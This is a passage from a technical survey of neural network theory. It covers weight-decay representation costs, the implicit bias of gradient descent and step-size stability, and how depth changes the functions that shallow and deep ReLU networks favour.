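The exponent does not depend on d, although the constant does. Lowering the bound still takes much more data in high dimensions. With ten inputs, halving h takes about 1,000 times as many data points and lowers the bound by only about 40 per cent.

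The exponent is the best possible if every data point is at least a fixed fraction of h from the edge. The target function can then be a single neuron that is active only in a cap that has depth proportional to h and contains no data. This neuron is zero at every data point, so the interpolant with the smallest penalty is the zero function, and the error is the size of the neuron. A neuron with penalty 1 that is active only on a cap of depth δ has a root-mean-square size of order δ^(3/4), so the error is of order h^(3/4).

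The inverse theorems use the interpolants to infer the smoothness of the target. If the interpolants converge to f in mean square as the data become denser, and their penalties stay below some fixed limit, then f has a finite penalty no larger than that limit. Conversely, if f has a finite penalty, no minimum-penalty interpolant can have a larger penalty than f, because f also fits the data. Bounded penalties therefore distinguish targets in this space from those outside it, just as they distinguish x² from √x in the one-input example.

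It is harder to show that f has a finite penalty from the speed of convergence alone. Two nearly identical neurons with large output weights of opposite sign almost cancel, so the difference between two networks can be small and still have a large penalty. Li and colleagues use dual certificates to limit how much the penalty can grow from one interpolant to the next. Their argument requires the neurons to be sufficiently distinct, as measured by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between neurons. If this eigenvalue is at least of order h^(2η) and the number of neurons is at most of order h^(−ν), then an error that falls faster than h^(ν/2+η) implies that f has a finite penalty.

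When the number of data points is of order h^(−d), the general limit on the number of neurons gives ν = d. The required rate is then faster than h^(d/2). With two or more inputs, h^(d/2) is already faster than the h^(3/4) that the direct theorem guarantees, so a target can belong to the space without meeting this condition. The correspondence is much tighter for kernel methods. Wenzel (2023), in *Sharp inverse statements for kernel interpolation*, proved that for a common class of kernels, the rate of convergence and the smoothness of the target determine each other. Li and colleagues leave open whether conditions that are easier to check could give networks an inverse theorem that matches the direct one.

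## 2020 to 2026: what gradient descent finds when no penalty is written in the loss

The theorems on weight decay describe the networks that minimise the loss plus the penalty. They do not show that training finds such a network, because the loss is not convex in the weights and gradient descent can stop elsewhere. They also do not cover the many networks trained without a penalty. For these, gradient descent still finds the smallest output weights that fit the data if the first layer is frozen. If both layers train, the network it finds depends on the loss, the starting weights and the step size.

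### Classification: weights that keep growing

In classification with labels −1 and +1, the logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). It falls as the output f(x) grows in the direction of the label y, but it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights. The weights grow slowly, and a single weight θ with loss log(1 + e^(−θ)) reaches about 7 after a training time of 1,000 and about 14 after 1,000,000.

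Since the weights never settle, we ask which function the network approaches apart from its scale. We can write the learned function as f = βg, where g has representation cost 1 and β grows. For large β, the loss is close to the average of e^(−β·yᵢg(xᵢ)), and the example with the smallest yᵢg(xᵢ) dominates it. This smallest value is the margin of g. The quantity −log(loss)/β exceeds the margin by at most about (log N)/β, which is 0.07 for N = 1,000 examples and β = 100. Among functions with the same large representation cost, the one with the largest margin therefore has nearly the lowest loss.

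This calculation does not show that gradient descent finds that function. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it does for linear classifiers, where the length of the weight vector replaces the cost. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, extended the result to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that both layers are trained with infinitesimally small steps and that the initial neurons cover all directions. If training converges in the sense described below, the rescaled network has the largest margin of all functions with cost 1. Equivalently, up to scale, it has the lowest cost of all functions whose output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 at every training point. Apart from a factor of 2, this cost is the representation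 cost with the hidden biases included in the penalty.

Chizat and Bach assume that the rescaled distribution of neurons and the relative influence of the training examples both converge, and they leave the proof of both open. Their main proof also needs a smoother neuron, such as a squared ReLU. Their separate theorem for the plain ReLU replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and requires an assumption they consider too strong. Neither theorem gives the number of neurons or the training time needed. The starting weights also matter, because neurons that all start identical stay identical.

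If the first layer is frozen and only the output layer trains, the network approaches the classifier with the largest margin under a squared penalty on the output weights. This is a kernel support vector machine, a standard classifier, and in this case Chizat and Bach do prove a convergence rate.

They compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons. The data formed nine small discs on a 3 × 3 grid, each with a randomly chosen class, and any inputs beyond the two grid coordinates were noise. With two inputs, training both layers gave class boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. With more inputs, training both layers gave a lower test error on average over 20 runs. Their error bounds suggest a reason. Both bounds contain a ratio that measures how close the two classes are, raised to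 a power of about (r + 3)/2. When both layers are trained, r can be the number of relevant inputs, but when only the output layer is trained, it is the total number of inputs. With 2 relevant inputs out of 15, the power is about 2.5 for training both layers and about 9 for training only the output layer.

Another run started from very large weights. The classifier first approached the largest margin for the neural tangent kernel, as expected in the kernel regime, and much later the largest margin for the representation cost. Squared error can reach zero at the first stage, so training with it would have ended there. The logistic loss keeps the weights growing until they are far from their starting values.

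### Squared error: no fixed rule for even one neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that when gradient descent trains a single ReLU neuron max(0, w·x) with squared error, the exact fit it finds cannot be described as the one with the smallest value of some function of the weights, unless that function is trivial.

The example has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any positive γ, the exact fits are the weight vectors (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1, and the smallest has s = 0. Starting from zero with infinitesimal steps, gradient descent ends at s ≈ −0.04 for γ = 1 and at s ≈ −0.21 for γ = 5.

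The neuron's on–off switch causes this. At first the second weight rises above zero, so the neuron responds to the third input although its target is 0. The resulting error pushes the third weight down, more strongly when γ is larger. Later the second weight falls towards −1, the neuron switches off on the third input, and the third weight stops changing.

Both values of γ allow the same fits, so a function minimised by gradient descent would have to take the same value at both end points. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to show that the function would have to be constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0. For a neuron with a trainable output weight, v·max(0, w·x), the only preference a fixed function can capture is for balance between the layers. Training from near zero keeps |v| and |w| nearly equal, but that balance does not determine how large they are.

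The theorem rules out any fixed penalty, including the representation cost, as an exact description of gradient descent on all networks. It does not rule out penalties that depend on the data, approximate penalties, exact rules in special limits such as the kernel regime, or upper bounds on how much the learned function can bend. For one neuron, the squared length of the weights is a fair approximation. A short calculation shows that infinitesimal steps never increase the distance from the weights w to any exact fit w*. If training starts from zero, that distance is initially |w*|, so the final weights are within |w*| of w* and at most twice as long as the shortest exact fit.

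### What the step size rules out

The step size sets one such bound. Suppose the loss along one direction of weight space is ½s(θ − a)², where s is the curvature. A gradient step of size η multiplies the distance θ − a by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1, this factor is −0.5 when s = 15, so the weight converges, but −1.5 when s = 25, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the curvature is at most 2/η in every direction. The largest curvature is called the sharpness, and a minimum that meets this condition is called stable.

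*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) turned the condition on the weights into a limit on the function. The network has one input and fits the data exactly, and the loss is half the mean squared error. The curvature of the loss in a unit direction u is then the average of (u·∇f(xᵢ))² over the data, where ∇f(xᵢ) lists the derivatives of the output at xᵢ with respect to all weights and biases. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so choosing u along the average gradient shows that the sharpness is at least the squared length of that average gradient.

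This length is easy to compute. The derivative with respect to the output bias is always 1. Take a neuron that is active on a fraction p of the data, and let m be the mean of those inputs and D their mean distance from the kink. Its average derivatives are |w|pD for the output weight, vpm for the input weight and vp for the hidden bias. The sum of their squares is

p²·(w²D² + v²(1 + m²)) ≥ 2|v||w|·p²D√(1 + m²).

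This is the same inequality that balances the two layers under weight decay, and it again produces the absolute slope change |v||w|. Let g(x) be the value of p²D√(1 + m²) for a kink at x, taking the smaller of the values for a left-facing and a right-facing neuron. Adding up all neurons gives 2/η ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x) dx, or

∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

A larger step size allows less bending. The limit uses absolute values, so it allows corners, but unlike the penalty from weight decay, it depends strongly on location. For many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at x = 0 and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. With a step size of η = 0.1, the slope can change by at most 68 at x = 0, but by up to about 55,000 at x = 0.9. Outside the range of the data, g is zero, so there is no limit on bending.

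The bound holds for any starting weights, and also for stochastic gradient descent, provided that no kink lies exactly on a data point. Mulayoff and colleagues remove this condition by adding a term that is small if the network has few surplus neurons relative to the number of examples. The bound does not determine which of the permitted functions training will find. In practice, though, the sharpness often rises during training to about 2/η and then stays near that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

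Their experiment followed this pattern. They trained a network of 80 neurons on 10 points from the same starting weights, using 200 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5. In the 183 usable runs, the final sharpness closely followed 2/η, where η is the step size, and larger steps gave smoother functions, especially near the centre of the data. In a separate run, tripling the step size near a minimum made the loss jump, and training ended at a different, smoother fit. With smaller starting weights, changing the step size below a certain threshold had no effect, because training already reached a minimum that was flat enough for those steps.

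*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) derives a related limit on the gradient of the learned function with respect to its input. For functions of several variables, *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a weighted form of the Radon penalty and shows that some functions fail the stability condition at every positive step size.

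### Noisy data with one input

If the targets contain noise, gradient descent with ordinary step sizes may be unable to settle at an exact fit. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers N evenly spaced inputs whose targets are pure noise of standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/N apart, so the slopes between them are of order σN. The slope changes by a similar amount at about N points, which gives every exact fit a weighted total bend of order σN². A stable exact fit therefore needs a step size of order 1/N² or less, however wide the network is.

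For networks that do not fit exactly, the curvature of the loss has a second part that depends on the errors. Qiao and colleagues bound this part and obtain

∫ |f″(x)|·g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max·(root-mean-square training error),

where the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, and x_max is at least 1. On any interval where g stays above a fixed positive value, this limits the ordinary total variation of the slope. The mean squared error there falls as N^(−4/5), ignoring logarithms, which is the rate that weight decay achieves and that no kernel method can match. Besides limits on the weights and on the bending of the true function, the theorem assumes that the network fits the training data at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that training gets this far, but it did in their experiments.

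A network of 100 neurons was trained on 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function. With a step size of 0.4 it learned a function with few pieces, and with 0.01 it followed the noise. The error was lowest at an intermediate step size, as it usually is at an intermediate strength of weight decay. Unexpectedly, the large steps moved most kinks outside the range of the data, where they no longer bend the function between the training points.

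### Many inputs: neurons active on few examples

With one input, a large step size looks like a substitute for weight decay. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that it is a poor one when there are many inputs. Their limit has the same form as before,

Σ |vⱼ||wⱼ|·gⱼ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)·(root-mean-square training error),

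where R is the radius of the ball that contains the data and gⱼ depends on where the neuron's kink cuts through the data.

The limit is weak near the edge of the ball. For data spread evenly over a unit ball in d dimensions, a neuron active only in a cap of depth ε responds to a share of the data of order ε^((d+1)/2). The weight g contains the square of this share times the mean distance from the kink, which is of order ε, so g is of order ε^(d+2). For ten inputs and a cap of depth 0.1, that is 10⁻¹², up to a constant factor, so such a neuron can have very large weights and still satisfy the limit. In high dimensions the ball also has room for exponentially many separate caps, each of which can have its own neuron. Liang and colleagues call the resulting pattern neural shattering, because the kinks cut the data into many small pieces.

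They prove that the generalisation gap, the difference between the error on training data and on new data, is at most of order N^(−1/(2d+2)) for every stable network, so it shrinks to zero as N grows, but very slowly. They also prove that, for d above 1, no method can guarantee a mean squared error that falls faster than N^(−2/(d+1)) for every function within such a weighted limit. With ten inputs, cutting this guaranteed error tenfold takes at least 300,000 times as much data. Under a fixed limit on the unweighted penalty, which weight decay imposes, the figure was 59.

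These results describe the worst stable networks, and the experiments suggest that gradient descent often does not avoid them. Liang and colleagues trained 2,048 neurons on 512 examples with ten inputs, a linear target and noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was active on at most about 10 per cent of the examples after training. The mean squared difference from the noiseless target was about 1.1, so the network had essentially memorised the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all neurons stayed active and the mean squared difference was 0.055. The large step size alone clearly did not prevent memorisation, although the comparison changes two settings at once and a linear target is an easy case for a penalty on bending.

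### Where the data lie and what each neuron receives

Most real data are not spread evenly over a ball. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) studies how the result changes with the shape of the data. If a kink passes through a central region where every dividing hyperplane leaves at least a fixed share of the data on each side, g cannot be small, and the step size limits the bend. Outside that region, the argument uses only the share of the data that lies there. The guarantees are therefore strong if most of the data lie deep inside the distribution.

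At the opposite extreme, the data lie on a sphere, and a hyperplane can separate each point from all the others. One neuron can then fit one of the N examples while changing the average curvature by only order 1/N. Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most N neurons that fits any labels between −D and D with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/N. For D = 1 and 1,000 examples, this bound is 1.003, so the network is stable for step sizes up to about 1.99. The step size therefore does not prevent the network from memorising noise in this case.

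Data at the other end lie on a few low-dimensional pieces. If the inputs come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap is at most of order N^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the input dimension. In an experiment with 50-dimensional inputs and noise of variance 1, networks trained on points from a sphere memorised the noise, and their mean squared difference from the true function was 1.02. For points from 20 lines, the difference was 0.07. With the same target function, networks fitted random Gaussian inputs quickly but resisted overfitting on MNIST images for tens of thousands of steps. The theorem does not strictly cover MNIST images, because they lie only roughly on low-dimensional pieces.

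The figures of 1.02 and 0.07 compare predictions at the training inputs, so they measure memorisation, not error on new inputs. A neuron that responds to a single training example may add little error at other inputs, as Kornowski and colleagues found for classification in very high dimensions.

The function g depends on the architecture as well as the data. In a convolutional network, each neuron receives only small patches of the input, such as 3 × 3 squares of an image, and applies the same weights to all of them. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* that for such a network with one hidden layer, g depends on the collection of patches instead of the whole inputs.

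One example takes points (z₁, z₂, z₃) on a sphere and pads them with zeros to (z₁, 0, 0, z₂, 0, 0, z₃, 0, 0). If each patch consists of three neighbouring coordinates, it has the form (t, 0, 0), so all patches lie on a line and a neuron can isolate only those at the two ends. If each patch instead consists of every third coordinate, one of the patches is the original point on the sphere, and a neuron can isolate any example. The two choices of patches lead to very different limits, even though the data and the number of connections are the same.

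For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and small patches of m coordinates, Liang and colleagues prove a generalisation gap of order N^(−1/6 + O(m/d)). Fully connected networks have no such guarantee in this case. They also prove that this guarantee fails for some data sets whose patches are easy to isolate. Patches of natural images from CIFAR-10 were concentrated and hard to isolate, which fits the success of convolutional networks on images. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and in deeper networks the patches change during training.

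| Inputs and network | Upper bound on the generalisation gap of stable networks, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread over a d-dimensional ball, fully connected | N^(−1/(2d+2)) |
| Mixture of m-dimensional balls, fully connected | N^(−1/(2m+4)) |
| On a sphere, fully connected | none, since a stable network can fit any labels |
| Evenly spread over a sphere, patches of m coordinates | N^(−1/6 + O(m/d)) |

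### Weight decay in practice

Adding weight decay restores a penalised minimum, but training takes time to approach it. For a neuron without a bias, v² − w² stays constant without weight decay, by the rule from Williams and colleagues described earlier. With weight decay of strength λ, the difference shrinks as e^(−2λt), falling to 1 per cent of its starting value after a training time of about 2.3/λ. For λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, that is about 230,000 steps. Until the two weights balance, the penalty on the neuron is larger than |v||w|, so the total variation of the slope does not describe it.

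Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization*, found in experiments that the time to reach the best performance also grew in proportion to 1/λ. A weak penalty can therefore have little effect in a short training run, even if the minimum of the penalised loss is very different from the unpenalised fit.

The common training method AdamW changes the penalty itself. It builds on Adam, which divides the gradient for each weight by a running measure s of that gradient's recent size. If the squared weights are part of the loss, Adam divides their gradient by s too. The divisor then cancels where training stops, and the condition for a minimum is the usual one. AdamW instead shrinks each weight separately, without dividing by s, which is why its weight decay is called decoupled. If the divisors settle at fixed values sⱼ, training stops where the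 loss gradient for each weight θⱼ equals −λsⱼθⱼ. This is the condition for a minimum of

loss + (λ/2)·Σ sⱼθⱼ².

The penalty is thus stronger on weights with large recent gradients. The sⱼ come from the training run, so no fixed multiple of the squared weights gives the same result.

Balancing reduces the penalty on a neuron with one input and divisors s_v and s_w to its smallest value, √(s_v·s_w)·|v||w|. If both divisors are 1 for one neuron and 0.01 for another, the penalty for the same change of slope is 100 times as large at the first neuron's kink as at the second's. The penalty on a kink is still finite, but the total penalty is a multiple of the total variation of the slope only if s_v·s_w is the same for every neuron.

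## 2021 to 2026: deeper networks

A deeper network has more than one hidden layer, and each takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The depth L is the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. The penalty C is now the sum of all squared weights divided by L. The representation cost R_L(f) is again the smallest penalty with which networks of depth L and any width can compute f or approximate it arbitrarily well. For L above 2, nobody has found a formula for R_L in terms of the derivatives of f. Most of what mathematicians know about R_L comes from simpler architectures and from inequalities.

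### Depth and low rank in linear networks

Without the ReLUs, a deep network computes f(x) = W_L⋯W₂W₁x, which is the same as multiplying x by a single matrix A. Extra layers add no new functions here, but they change the cost. If every layer is a single number and their product is a, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

(1/L)·(w₁² + … + w_L²) ≥ |a|^(2/L),

with equality when all the weights have the same size. A matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions by factors σ₁, σ₂, …, its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero ones. A deep linear network can handle each direction separately and give every layer the factor σᵢ^(1/L). This leads to the cost

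R_L(A) = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

Ongie and Parhi review the theorem from the matrix literature that no other factorisation has a lower penalty.

The functions (x₁, 0) and (0, x₂) each keep one input and discard the other. Their matrices have rank one, and each has a representation cost of 1 at every depth L. Their average, (x₁/2, x₂/2), has two singular values of ½, so its cost is 2·(½)^(2/L). This is 1 at L = 2, about 1.26 at L = 3 and 1.41 at L = 4, and it approaches 2 as L grows. The average of two functions with norm 1 has norm at most 1, so the cost is not a norm for L above 2, and the functions with cost at most 1 do not form a convex set.

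Small singular values add relatively more to the penalty as the depth L increases. A singular value of 0.01 adds 0.01 at L = 2, 0.1 at L = 4 and about 0.4 at L = 10. As L goes to infinity, the contribution of each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank of A.

This can break a tie between matrices that have the same cost at L = 2. Suppose we know only that the first output is 1 for the input (1, 0) and the second output is 1 for the input (0, 1). The matrix A then has ones on its diagonal, and its other two entries are free. If both equal t, with t between −1 and 1, the singular values are 1 + t and 1 − t. At L = 2, all these matrices have the lowest cost, 2. At L = 4, the lowest cost is √2 ≈ 1.41, and only t = 1 and t = −1 achieve it. In both cases A has rank one, and the two outputs are equal up to sign. Halfway between these solutions, at t = 0, the cost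 is still 2.

How the layers are connected also affects which functions weight decay favours. Ongie and Parhi report that in linear convolutional networks, weight decay favours functions with few frequencies rather than functions of low rank.

### Adding linear layers to a ReLU network

Now put L − 2 extra linear layers in front of a single layer of ReLU neurons. The matrices before the ReLUs multiply to a matrix A, whose rows are the neurons' input weights. With output weights v, the linear formula gives the penalty

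(1/L)·[(L − 1)·Σσᵢ^(2/(L−1)) + |v|²],

where the σᵢ are the singular values of A.

With one input, A is a single column, and its only singular value is its length |A|. Balancing the layers then reduces the penalty to (|A||v|)^(2/L), and rescaling the individual neurons reduces |A||v| to Σ|vⱼ||wⱼ|. A function's minimum penalty is therefore its minimum penalty with one hidden layer, raised to the power 2/L. Raising to this power preserves order, so the same functions fit the data exactly with the smallest penalty, including any ties.

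With several inputs, the order can change. Compare

p(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and q(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₁ − 1).

Both p and q have two neurons and a penalty of 2 at L = 2. With added linear layers, the smallest penalty for p stays at 2, but for q it falls to 2^(2/L), which is 1.41 at L = 4 and approaches 1 as L grows. The neurons of q share one input direction, so their matrix A has rank one.

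Ongie and Willett, and later Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, studied networks of this kind. Ongie and Parhi report that as the number of linear layers grows, the penalty on the function converges to its index rank, which is the number of directions in input space along which the function varies. Weight decay on one hidden layer already favours functions that vary along few directions, and adding linear layers strengthens this effect.

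### Stacks of smoothness penalties

Heiss and colleagues analysed networks with several layers of ReLUs by dividing them into stacks. Each stack is a network with one hidden layer, and its outputs, called the bottleneck, are the inputs of the next stack. The bottleneck may also have a ReLU. A network of m stacks has L = 2m layers of weights and computes a composition of m functions h₁, …, h_m.

Once we have chosen these functions, we can minimise the weights of each stack separately. In the convention used here, the cost is

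R(f) = min (1/m)·[P(h₁) + … + P(h_m)],

where P is the penalty for one hidden layer with several outputs, and the minimum is over all ways of writing f as such a composition. Heiss and colleagues prove that if the hidden layers inside the stacks are wide enough, every optimal network solves the corresponding function problem exactly. They also describe the limit in which the bottlenecks widen. If one stack has a frozen first layer, its term in the sum becomes the squared penalty for random neurons.

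A rescaling shows how the penalties combine. Doubling h₁ and halving the inputs of h₂ leaves the composition unchanged, but it doubles P(h₁) and halves P(h₂). We can therefore make all m penalties equal, which gives

R(f)^m = min P(h₁)·P(h₂)⋯P(h_m).

Composition can increase the amount of bending exponentially while the cost, an average over the stacks, stays the same. Take

h(z) = 1 − max(0, 2z − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2z),

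a tent with its peak at z = ½ and slopes of 2 and −2, so P(h) = 4. Let each bottleneck apply a ReLU, which cuts off the negative values outside the interval from 0 to 1. Composing m of these tents, for m of at least 2, gives a sawtooth with 2^(m−1) peaks of height 1 and slopes of ±2^m. The total variation of its slope is 2·4^m.

With ten tents, the sawtooth has 512 peaks. A network with one hidden layer needs a weight penalty of 2,097,152 to compute it, while the ten stacks, with 20 layers of weights, need at most 4. Little of this gap comes from dividing the sum of squared weights by 2 in the shallow network and by 20 in the deep one, because the sums themselves are about 4.2 million and 80.

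### What holds for all deep ReLU networks

Ongie and Parhi proved several properties of R_L for ordinary fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. Multiplying every weight matrix by α^(1/L), and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies the function by α and the penalty by α^(2/L). At L = 10, a function 1,000 times as large therefore has a penalty only about four times as large. R_L(f + g) is also at most R_L(f) + R_L(g), because running two networks side by side and adding their outputs produces f + g.

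It follows that R_L^(L/2) scales like a norm, since it doubles when f doubles. However, it satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor, so mathematicians call it a quasi-norm. (Strictly, it is a quasi-seminorm, because constant functions have zero cost.)

To prove that the functions with cost at most 1 do not form a convex set, Ongie and Parhi use ReLU versions of the linear example, such as (max(0, x₁ + 1), 0) and (0, max(0, x₂ + 1)). Each costs 1. Near the origin, their average has the same slopes as (x₁/2, x₂/2). The proof then needs a lower bound on the cost of this average, which comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of all the slopes of f at a point. At almost every point, the product of its k largest singular values is at most

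(R_L(f)/k)^(kL/2).

For the average and k = 2, this gives ¼ ≤ (R_L/2)^L, so the cost is at least 2^(1−2/L), as in the linear network. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced the initial proof, and Ongie and Parhi rewrote it with help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The result requires L above 2, at least two inputs, at least two outputs and a domain that contains a small ball, so it does not cover the common case of a single output. It also leaves open whether some true norm stays within constant factors of the quasi-norm.

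For k = 1, the same inequality implies that f is nowhere steeper than R_L(f)^(L/2). Weight decay therefore always limits the slope, but when R_L(f) = 4, the limit is 16 at L = 4 and about a million at L = 20.

Ongie and Parhi also proved a representer theorem. For N training examples and any loss that grows without limit as the predictions do, some network with at most N² neurons in each hidden layer minimises the loss plus λR_L, whatever the depth and the number of outputs. If every hidden layer has at least N² neurons, every global minimum of the loss plus weight decay gives a function that minimises the loss plus λR_L. The proof applies the compression argument of Shenouda and colleagues to one layer at a time, without raising the penalty or changing any prediction on the training data.

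### How much a further layer adds

Any function with a finite cost at depth L also has a finite cost at depth L + 1. A new final layer can pass each output through unchanged, using the identity t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). For D outputs, this gives

R_{L+1}(f) ≤ (2L·R_L(f) + 2D)/(L + 1).

When there are at least two inputs, some functions, such as the pyramid, have an infinite penalty with two layers of weights (L = 2) but a finite one with three (L = 3).

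No one knows whether a fourth layer gives a finite penalty to any function that three layers don't, or whether enough layers give a finite penalty to every function with bounded slope. No one knows whether a fourth layer adds any functions even for exact computation by finite networks. Ongie and Parhi cite a recent result that three layers of weights can compute every function of up to 11 inputs that consists of finitely many linear pieces. Nobody has found such a function, with any number of inputs, that needs more than three layers.

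Rank appears again as the number of layers L goes to infinity. For functions f made of finitely many linear pieces, Jacot showed that R_L(f) ends up between two nonlinear versions of rank, the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the Jacobian of f at any point where the Jacobian exists. The bottleneck rank is the smallest number r such that f can be computed by compressing the input to r numbers and then computing the outputs from these alone.

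The upper limit comes from a network that compresses the input to r numbers in a few layers, copies them through many more, and then computes the outputs. The squared weights in each copying layer add up to r, so the average sum per layer approaches r as the network gets deeper.

The Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank can differ. Suppose a function sends three separate wedges of the plane to three rays in different directions, and everything between the wedges to zero. At each point it varies in at most one direction, so its Jacobian rank is 1. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because a single number can only rise or fall from zero, which is not enough to distinguish three rays. Jacot conjectured that the cost always converges to the bottleneck rank, which would make the limit 2 here. Ongie and Parhi extended the lower bound, the Jacobian rank, to all functions with bounded slope, but the corresponding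 upper bound remains open for functions that no finite network computes.

With a single output, both ranks are 1 for every nonconstant function, so the costs of a straight line, the tent and the tent with the spike of height 1,000 all approach 1 as L grows. The tent with the spike needs many layers to get close to 1, because its slopes reach about 4,000 and the slope limit therefore gives it a cost of at least 2.3 at L = 20 and 1.18 at L = 100. But at a fixed λ, the penalty of a sufficiently deep network hardly distinguishes the three functions.

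### Fewer examples with a second hidden layer

The values of R₂(f) and R₃(f) depend on how the penalty combines the layers, so comparing them gives little information about learning. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the number of training examples that networks of each depth need. The penalty in this paper includes the biases.

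Each input consists of two random unit vectors in d dimensions. The target function multiplies their inner product by √d and applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1. Parkinson and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d to bring the expected squared error down to 0.0001. This holds for every strength of weight decay, even one chosen with knowledge of the target. With two hidden layers, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough to bring the squared error below ε with high probability.

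The shallow network fails because it can fit the examples with too small a weight penalty. With probability at least one half, some network with one hidden layer fits all N examples with a penalty of at most about 45·N^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is only slightly more than proportional to N when the input dimension d is large. Weight decay selects a function whose penalty is no higher than this, but any good approximation of the target has a penalty exponential in d. The learned function therefore cannot be close to the target until N is exponentially large.

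A network with two hidden layers can approximate the inner product in the first and compute the sawtooth in the second, with a weight penalty of order d^(5/2). Known bounds limit the gap between training and test error to the order of this penalty cubed, divided by √N, so a number of training samples N of order d¹⁵ is enough to keep the gap below a fixed level.

In the same setting, Parkinson and colleagues also show that if one hidden layer can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in d, so can two. They believe two hidden layers need fewer examples than their bounds give. A more serious limitation is that the target they use to show the advantage of two hidden layers oscillates faster as d grows, which may be untypical of the functions people want to learn. The theorems also assume that training finds the best trade-off between error and weight size, or comes close to it.

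### Adding up paths instead of squares

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, use a complexity measure that leads to much stricter limits on oscillation. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input through the neurons to the output, then add up the products. This sum is the network's path norm. With several inputs, the length of a neuron's input weight vector replaces its individual input weights. The complexity of a function is the smallest path norm with which a network of a given depth can compute or approximate it. Unlike the weight-decay penalty, this complexity is a true norm at every depth.

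For one hidden layer, the path norm is Σ|vⱼ||wⱼ|, the balanced weight penalty. With one input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that extra layers can reduce the norm by at most a factor of 2. Their version uses a bounded interval and includes the biases in the norm. With unpenalised biases and functions on the whole line, the argument is short. Let

I(f) = |f′(−∞)| + ∫|f″(x)| dx + |f′(+∞)|,

which is the total variation the slope would have if it started and ended at zero. For a straight line of slope w, I is 2|w|. Applying a ReLU never increases I. Where f dips below zero, it enters with some slope −a and leaves with some slope b, so its slope changes by at least a + b in between. The ReLU replaces this part by a flat one, and the slope then changes by a on the way in and by b on the way out, which adds up to the same a + b. The same reasoning covers a function that stays negative all the way to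 one end.

For a weighted sum of neurons, I is at most the sum of each neuron's I times the absolute value of its weight. Applying this bound layer by layer shows that I(f) is at most twice the path norm. The penalty for one hidden layer, given by the 2019 formula, is at most I(f), so the path norm is at least half that penalty, however many layers the network has.

The factor of 2 is the best possible. The function

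f(x) = 0.01·max(0, x + ½) − 0.99·max(0, x − ½)

has a path norm of 1. It rises gently, turns at x = ½ and falls below zero soon afterwards. A second ReLU cuts off the negative part without increasing the path norm, but it adds a corner. The slope now changes by 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, a total of 1.98.

The limit also applies to a network with several inputs along any straight line through its input space, because the network restricted to that line is a network with one input. Rapid oscillations still require a large norm at every depth, even if they are tiny. The wave cos(10πx)/(40π) has a height of only 0.008, but the total variation of its slope between −1 and 1 is 10, so its norm is at least 5.

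Depth can still matter when there are several inputs. The pyramid has an infinite norm with one hidden layer and a finite norm with two, as it does under weight decay. Nakhleh and Nowak do not know whether further layers add functions. For one input, they conjecture that the set of functions with norm at most 1 stops growing at L = 3. They also show that smooth variants of the ReLU, such as the GELU and SiLU, give the same function spaces, although the constants relating the norms can grow with depth.

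Their representer theorem gives a much larger bound on the width than N². For a network with L layers of weights, the first hidden layer can have up to N^(L−1) neurons, which is a million for N = 100 examples and L = 4. They explain that their norm encourages each neuron to have few incoming connections but does not necessarily remove whole neurons.

### Why weight decay tolerates oscillation

The sawtooth has a small weight-decay penalty but a large path norm because the two measures scale differently with the weights. Doubling every weight in a 20-layer network without biases multiplies both the function and its path norm by 2²⁰, or about a million, but multiplies the weight-decay penalty by only 4.

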